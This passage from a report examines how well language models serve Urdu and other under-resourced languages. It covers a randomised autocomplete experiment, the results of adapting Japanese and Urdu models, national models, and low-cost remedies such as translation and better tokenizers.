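The effect of AI on writing is the only harm in this section that researchers have observed in people, in a randomised experiment. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote four short pieces in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o suggested the next few words to 65 participants, who could accept each suggestion with one key. The rest wrote without help.

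The suggestions tended to be Western. The most common ones for the food and festival tasks included "is pizza because" and "is christmas because". Even so, an average of 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' finished pieces came from the model, compared with 42% for the Americans.

The paper reports that the suggestions led the Indian participants to write more like the Americans, in both what they wrote about and how they described it. With suggestions, they sometimes described Indian food and festivals as an outsider would. Because the suggestions were assigned at random, the difference probably comes from the model and not from the kind of person who chooses to use one.

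The paper's claim that Americans gained more in efficiency is weaker. The suggestions cut the average time for a task from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians, and from 232 to 161 for Americans. Indians therefore saved slightly more time, though the difference could be due to chance. Americans gained more only per accepted suggestion, and Indians accepted more suggestions.

The paper also reports that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often, in 63.5% of tasks compared with 59.4%, and calls the difference highly significant. But the test compared 100 random resamples of the same tasks, and adding more resamples would make almost any difference look significant, however little data there was. The gap of about 4 points is smaller than the spread of the resampled figures in either group, so it could easily be due to chance.

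This harm comes from the model's Western default, not from weak support for Indian languages. Everyone was writing in English, which nearly all the Indians spoke, and 85% of them had a university degree. As with advice, the model could move away from this default: when the text already mentioned something Indian, the suggestions became Indian too. But autocomplete in an email program gives users no place to explain where they live, and someone who has typed only "My favourite festival" gets Christmas.

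The participants wrote a few short pieces with one 2024 model, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts or whether daily users of such tools learn to ignore them.

### What users gain

The same experiment also found a benefit. Indian participants finished 35% faster with suggestions, even though the suggestions suited them less well. Someone who has to write in a second language at work might accept a blander style in return for that speed, and could reasonably object to researchers calling it harm.

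The Copilot data suggest that schooling is the main benefit in poorer countries. Daepp and Slaughter found that schoolwork was the main purpose of most users in two-thirds of countries, and that it was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation of −0.64 with income per person). Leisure use was more common in richer countries (0.69). This was surprising because studies of the early internet had found that less advantaged people used it more for entertainment and less for information.

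The researchers offer three possible explanations. Students may be among the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poor countries were at an earlier stage of adoption. People in rich countries may have been using paid rivals for their work. Or people in poorer countries may have a greater need for help with learning. The data aren't enough to choose between these explanations. They also show only that people asked for help with schoolwork, not that they learned anything, because the totals barely distinguish pupils who copy answers from those who work through explanations.

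To measure learning gains from an AI tutor, researchers need a trial that tests pupils afterwards. A trial of a tutor only in English would not show whether the tutor's language matters. For that, researchers would have to assign pupils in Karachi at random to the same tutor in English or in Urdu, and compare both groups with pupils who had ordinary lessons. If the English tutor worked as well as the Urdu one, improving models' Urdu would matter less for schooling than it seems. If the English tutor worked only for pupils who already read English well, it would widen the gap between them and their classmates.

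### Getting round the problem

People who know English can use it to avoid most of the performance gap, as well as the extra tokens that Urdu needs. They still encounter the Western assumptions, as the Indian writers found. They may also have to translate the answer for a parent or a customer, which can add their own errors to the model's.

Roman Urdu is another option, but the evidence for it is mixed. With Roman Urdu, models gave better medical answers and labelled abusive posts more consistently, but translated idioms worse. A user could type in Roman Urdu and ask for the reply in Urdu script, but would have no easy way to know which form works better for a given question.

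These workarounds depend on skills that are unevenly spread. A Pakistani who knows only Punjabi and some Urdu cannot use English. By Microsoft's figures, 48.2% of people in the Global South have basic digital skills, compared with 70.1% in the North. People who can't read can't use a text chatbot in any language, as Misra and colleagues note of countries whose official language is well resourced.

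For people who can't read, voice could help most, since a farmer could ask about a crop disease aloud and listen to the reply. Microsoft counts tools that go beyond text among the reasons for Asia's growth, although its figures don't separate the effect of voice from that of images or better text. The language problem is also harder with speech, because the software has to recognise how people in a particular district talk, and Punjabi and Sindhi speakers would need it to work in their own languages. A listener who can't read also has fewer ways to check an answer, so mistakes would matter more.

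Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection or a computer. Even a model fluent in their language would not help them until they had these.

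## What has been tried to close the gap

For people who are already online, the most common remedy is continual pre-training, which means training an existing model further on text in the target language. The existing model is usually one that anyone may download. This costs far less than building a model from scratch, because another company has already paid for the general training.

### Further training in Japanese

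The best evidence on what this achieves comes from Japan, where several teams have adapted the same open models. Takase and Honda compared four adapted models with the original models, and with two that Japanese teams had trained from scratch on data with a large share of Japanese text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Japanese translations of English maths and knowledge tests. The last column gives the average score on three tests of Japanese culture.

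| Model | Parameters (billions) | Maths | Knowledge | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 53.2 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
| Swallow (adapted from Llama 3.1) | 8 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 76.0 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| ABEJA (adapted from Qwen2.5) | 32 | 32.8 | 58.1 | 68.0 |
| ELYZA (adapted from Qwen2.5) | 32 | 69.2 | 62.9 | 61.7 |
| Sarashina2.2 (from scratch) | 3 | 60.4 | 30.2 | 67.4 |
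| LLM-jp-3.1 (from scratch) | 13 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 67.1 |

Swallow gained about 7 points on each translated test and 26 on Japanese culture. Adaptation did not always bring such gains. ABEJA's score on Japanese maths fell by more than half, though its English maths improved slightly, so it had probably not lost its ability to do arithmetic. Bakeneko, the fourth adapted model, gained 14 points on the translated knowledge test but nothing on culture. It gained almost as much on the English version, so most of that improvement probably did not come from learning Japanese.

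Sarashina2.2 scored about as high on Japanese culture as ABEJA, which is ten times its size, and much higher than the original Qwen2.5. It scored about half as high as either model on the translated knowledge test.

Takase and Honda then looked for what predicted the scores. They measured the cost of training a model as its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it trained on, and estimated how much of that cost went on Japanese from the mix of languages the models generate. Scores on the translated tests followed the total cost, whatever the language of the text. Scores on Japanese culture followed the cost spent on Japanese:

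score = a + b × log₁₀(cost spent on Japanese)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points.

Suppose each tenfold increase in the computing used for a language adds 10 points to its score, and developers have used 1,000 units for Japanese and 10 for Urdu. Urdu is then 20 points behind. Another 90 units for Urdu would raise its total to 100 and its score by 10 points, while the same 90 units for Japanese would add only 0.4 points. Closing the remaining 10-point gap would take another 900 units for Urdu. A language that has received little computing therefore gains a lot from a small addition, but to catch up completely it needs the same total as the other language.

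The fit is modest, with the line accounting for 60% of the variation between models (R²) on the translated tests and 57% on the cultural tests. A looser fit is expected because the models came from different teams that made many other choices. None had more than 32 billion parameters, and the study left out mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. Takase and Honda expect the same pattern in other languages, but tested only Japanese because no other language had enough adapted models and cultural tests.

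They conclude that continual pre-training has no cost advantage over training from scratch. This is true of cultural knowledge per unit of computing spent on Japanese, but it would be misleading advice for a team with little money, because continual pre-training gives such a team the original model's general abilities for free. LLM-jp's developers paid for all of their model's training, and it scored less than half as high as the models adapted from Qwen2.5 on the translated knowledge test.

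### Two Urdu models

Shafique and colleagues built Alif, an Urdu model, cheaply by adapting the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it on 200,000 Urdu Wikipedia articles, then on 105,339 examples of requests with good replies. About half of these examples were synthetic. To generate them, the team gave GPT-4o six sample tasks at a time, four of them written by people, and it produced twenty new tasks with answers. Software discarded near-duplicates, and native speakers corrected the rest. The team also included about 20,000 English examples, because a model trained only on a new language tends to lose what it knew (catastrophic forgetting).

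The computing cost $64, for one graphics processor rented for 39 hours at $1.64 an hour. The team saved money with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a smaller set of added ones, about 15% as many in this case. That figure excludes the work of the people who corrected the data.

Hassan, Ahmed and Awais (2026) thought that Alif had been trained on too little Urdu. In *Qalb*, they started from the same base model and trained it on 1.84 billion tokens of Urdu from news sites, literary archives, religious books and government documents, and 140 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They then used Alif's published examples to turn it into an assistant. This also took only one graphics processor.

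Both teams reported large gains, but other researchers' tests gave a different picture. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Alif | Qalb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alif's own Urdu test, with GPT-4o as judge | 45.7 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| UrduMMLU, English instructions | 43.3 | 34.7 | 34.8 |
| UrduMMLU, Urdu instructions | 43.8 | 32.7 | 35.5 |
| UrduMMLU science questions, Urdu instructions | 46.5 | 33.3 | 36.3 |

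Both models did worse on UrduMMLU's multiple-choice exam questions than the Llama assistant Meta built from the same base model. Guessing would score 25% on these questions.

### Why the scores disagree

Alif's own test favoured Alif. Its developers used GPT-4o to help make both the training examples and the test questions, by the same method, and GPT-4o also judged the answers. It marked the model's answer and a reference answer out of ten, and the score was the ratio between the two marks. A model trained to write like GPT-4o should do well on such a test. Qalb was trained on the same examples, so it had the same advantage. Hassan and colleagues had native speakers check the judgements, and the speakers agreed with GPT-4o more than 85% of the time. This makes the marking more credible, but the questions still resemble the training data.

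Alif, Qalb and Llama 3.1 all have 8 billion parameters, which helps explain why they are so far behind larger models such as Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. But size cannot explain why Alif and Qalb did worse than Llama 3.1.

The format of the test explains only a small part of the result. If the unusable answers from Alif and Qalb had been as accurate as their other answers, Qalb would have scored 40.0% with Urdu instructions and Alif 37.4%, both still below Llama's 43.8%.

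A more likely cause is that the cheap training did some damage. Alif also did worse in English, scoring 61.8% on the original MMLU against 68.0% for Meta's assistant, and Shafique and colleagues acknowledge that it lost some specialised knowledge. Meta's assistant had also been through Meta's post-training, whereas Alif and Qalb were trained on a much smaller set of examples instead. Researchers could test this by giving the pretrained Llama the same examples without any extra Urdu text. If it scored as badly as Qalb, the cause would be the examples rather than the Urdu text.

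The training did improve Alif's grammar. On the sentence pairs tested by Adeeba and colleagues, it chose the right sentence 93.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The gain was largest on some of the harder points, such as matching the verb to its subject, where accuracy rose from 76.6% to 83.1%. So a few dozen hours of training can improve a model's Urdu without improving its knowledge of the subjects that Urdu speakers study.

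Another adapted model, UrduLLaMA 1.1, builds on Meta's post-training instead of replacing it. In *Instruction-Tuned Urdu LLMs*, Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2026) trained the finished assistant on 800 million tokens of Urdu and 432,000 examples. On their own test of 14 culturally specific subjects, the new model scored 65.3, compared with 50.7 for the original and 62.7 for the much larger Llama 3.3. A language model again marked the answers, but Urdu linguists also preferred the new model, rating it 3.51 out of 5 against 2.61 for the original. Tabassum and colleagues did not test UrduLLaMA 1.1, so there is no direct comparison with Alif and Qalb.

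### Collecting text and examples

Developers of these models can easily collect text by scraping news sites, but this mostly yields pages that other developers can also find. Volunteers have sent Common Crawl the addresses of good pages. The UrduLM team corrected text from scanned books by hand, which is slower than scraping but adds material that was not online.

Examples written by people cost more than synthetic ones, but the cost is not prohibitive. Alif's team paid the people who corrected its data 1,000 Pakistani rupees an hour, four times the minimum wage. At that rate, and at ten minutes per example, paying people to write replacements for all 51,686 synthetic examples would have taken about 8,600 hours and cost 8.6 million rupees, or about $31,000 at 280 rupees to the dollar. This is nearly 500 times Alif's computing bill, but a small sum for a leading AI company or a government.

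It is still unclear whether human-written examples would also change a model's assumptions. Alif's examples included 9,002 on ethics that were meant to reflect regional norms, but GPT-4o drafted them, and its answers tend to resemble those of people from northern Europe unless it is told otherwise. Native speakers corrected the drafts, but the paper does not report whether Alif's advice on marriage or family duties differs from Llama's.

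Governments hold a great deal of Urdu text in court records, school textbooks and official archives. The Express Tribune's *Urdu AI model Buraq to keep data at home* (2026) describes a Pakistani policy that sets common rules for classifying, sharing and publishing public data, and a planned open-data system. Both support digital public services rather than language models, but they could also supply training text if ministries release Urdu documents, not only tables of figures.

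### A more balanced mixture

Developers can also train a model from the start on a more even mixture of languages, but this is expensive because covering more languages takes a larger model and more text.

A model that closes the gap can still do worse in Japanese than one that favours English. LLM-jp, trained on text that was about a third Japanese, got 66.0% of the maths problems right in Japanese and 57.2% in English, so its Japanese users were no longer at a disadvantage. But Qwen2.5, which favours English, got 76.0% in Japanese. A company could also equalise its model's scores by making it worse in English, which would help nobody.

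Including a language in the training text is not enough if the model is weak overall. BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models released a few years ago, was trained on text that included Urdu, yet its versions with 1 to 7 billion parameters scored between 25% and 31% on UrduMMLU, close to guessing. When the instructions were in Urdu, one of these versions gave unusable answers to 74% of the questions.

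The Canadian company Cohere trained Aya Expanse mainly for 23 languages, which include Hindi, Persian and Arabic but not Urdu. The model still averaged 68.9 in Alif's comparison of small models on three English tests translated into Urdu, behind Alif's 75.5 but well ahead of Llama 3.1's 49.6. GPT-4o did the translation and the marking, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the result suggests that more training on related and neighbouring languages may improve a model's Urdu too.

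### National models

Governments have their own reasons to pay for models. Pakistan's minister for IT told a conference in Seoul in October 2026 that the country was building Buraq, a large language model trained on Urdu and regional languages. It was also buying computing capacity so that Pakistani data would be processed inside Pakistan. According to The Express Tribune, the minister called AI the last layer of a programme that begins with digital identity, payments and data exchange. No one outside the government has published test results for Buraq.

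Faisal (2026), in *Pakistan Says It Has Built Its Own AI Model*, a December article on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports that the ministry's yearbook for 2024–25 mentions a home-grown language model. The yearbook does not name the model, give its size or list its languages, so it is unclear whether the model is Buraq or an earlier project.

India is further ahead. Its government's IndiaAI Mission has chosen several companies to build models from scratch, and one of them, Chariot, launched its first in November 2026. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) describes a language model that has about 11 billion parameters and uses 4 billion of them for each token, along with a companion model that produces speech. The system covers English and ten Indian languages. Smaller versions, down to 745 million parameters, can run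 on laptops and phones, which helps where internet connections are slow or expensive.

Saudi Arabia's *ALLaM* (2024), a family of models for Arabic and English, is an older example of the same policy.

National models are unlikely to be the best at general tasks in their languages. Chariot-1 is tiny compared with models that have trillions of parameters, and Korean companies' models did much worse than GPT-5.5 at searching the Korean web. A state may still want its own model to keep medical or court records within the country, or to avoid depending on a foreign company that can change its prices.

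A national programme also favours the languages its government cares about. The tokenizer of the Indian model Sarvam-1 handles Hindi very efficiently but Urdu very badly, although tens of millions of Indians speak Urdu. Buraq could similarly handle Balochi or Pashto badly if its developers concentrated on Urdu.

### Translating first, and other cheap measures

Users and app developers can try some remedies without training a model. The simplest is to have the model translate a question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Takase and Honda cite a 2023 study in which models did better on translated maths problems when told to reason in English. Reasoning in English can also save money by using fewer tokens. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, reasoning that takes 2,000 tokens in English would take about 3,300 in Urdu, while translating a short question adds perhaps a hundred.

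Translating questions into English can recover at most what a model loses by working in the original language. The largest drop that Faheem, Ullah and colleagues found on medical questions in *U-MIRAGE* was 10%, which would take a model from 80 correct answers in 100 in English to 72 in Urdu. If translation garbles 5 of the 100 questions, and the model gets a quarter of those right by luck, it would answer 95 × 0.80 + 5 × 0.25, or about 77, correctly, which is 5 more than in Urdu. If translation garbles more than about 15, the model would do better working in Urdu.

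Translation helps the leading models little in school science, because they already answer almost every question correctly in Urdu. It is more useful for small models, which handle Urdu less well, and for hard problems that need long reasoning.

Translating a question into English does not help if the model does not have the relevant knowledge in any language. Translation adds no facts about an Urdu poet, for example, or about a local court's procedure or a district's crops if few people have written about them in English. Takase and Honda's results are consistent with this, since greater general ability raised scores much more on translated tests than on tests of Japanese culture.

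Adding solved examples to the prompt is another easy measure. Tabassum and colleagues gave four small models five worked questions before each new question. With Urdu instructions, the models' average score rose from 47.4% to 49.6%. The examples showed the models how to answer but could not supply missing knowledge. Automatic proofreading removed most grammar errors from the Urdu stories, but it cannot supply missing knowledge either.

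A better tokenizer makes Urdu cheaper to process, but replacing the tokenizer of an existing model is not cheap, because the model's parameters are tied to the vocabulary it was trained with. The approach therefore suits new models best. *DunbaaBERT* is a family of small Urdu models trained from scratch on 17 gigabytes of text, with vocabularies of 32,000, 52,000 and 96,000 tokens chosen for Urdu alone. They compete well with other models at tasks such as sorting news and detecting offensive language, but they are encoders, so they cannot hold a conversation. Small specialised models are still good value for a single task. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) used only about 200 hours of computing to adapt three models to a range of Urdu tasks.

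### Bigger models or more Urdu?

Researchers disagree about whether languages such as Urdu need dedicated investment. Some think the leading companies will close the gap simply by building better models. The strongest evidence is how quickly the gap has already narrowed, as in the Yoruba scores of Anthropic's best models between 2025 and 2026. A larger model also did better on local subjects. With Urdu instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 got 37.6% of UrduMMLU's humanities questions right and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 got 56.1%, while the two models built for Urdu scored about 30%.

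Takase and Honda argue the opposite, that languages will increasingly need investment of their own. The best evidence is Sarashina2.2, which outperformed a general model ten times its size on knowledge of Japanese culture. UrduLLaMA 1.1 also beat the much larger Llama 3.3 in 8 of 14 subjects, though on a test made by UrduLLaMA's developers.

The progress of the leading models is weaker evidence that scale closes the gap than it seems, because companies do not publish how much they spend on each language. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better than its rivals on Urdu literature, but that may be because Google trained a stronger model overall or because it has more Urdu text.

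Under Takase and Honda's formula, the two views are also less opposed than they sound. The formula measures the computing used on a language as parameters multiplied by text, so a company that trains a model ten times larger on the same text also uses ten times as much computing on Urdu. Suppose a company has used a million units of computing, of which 100 (0.01%) went to Urdu. It could raise the Urdu figure tenfold by scaling up everything, which would take another 9 million units, or by adding 900 units of Urdu training alone. If the formula holds at that size, both would raise the model's score on Urdu culture by the same number of points.

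Extra training on Urdu would therefore cost a company that already has a strong model less than a thousandth of the original budget. The obstacle is finding enough text, because adding those 900 units to a model of the same size would take ten times as much Urdu as before, or the same pages repeated many times, which helps less. Using a larger model instead would require no new text.

This is a good reason to spend public money on text and examples before models. Alif and Qalb both started from a Llama model released in 2024, and much better open models have appeared since. But Hassan and colleagues could reuse Alif's examples within a year. Any developer could use a well-corrected archive of Urdu poetry or newspapers to train the next model, including the large companies that would not have paid to digitise it.
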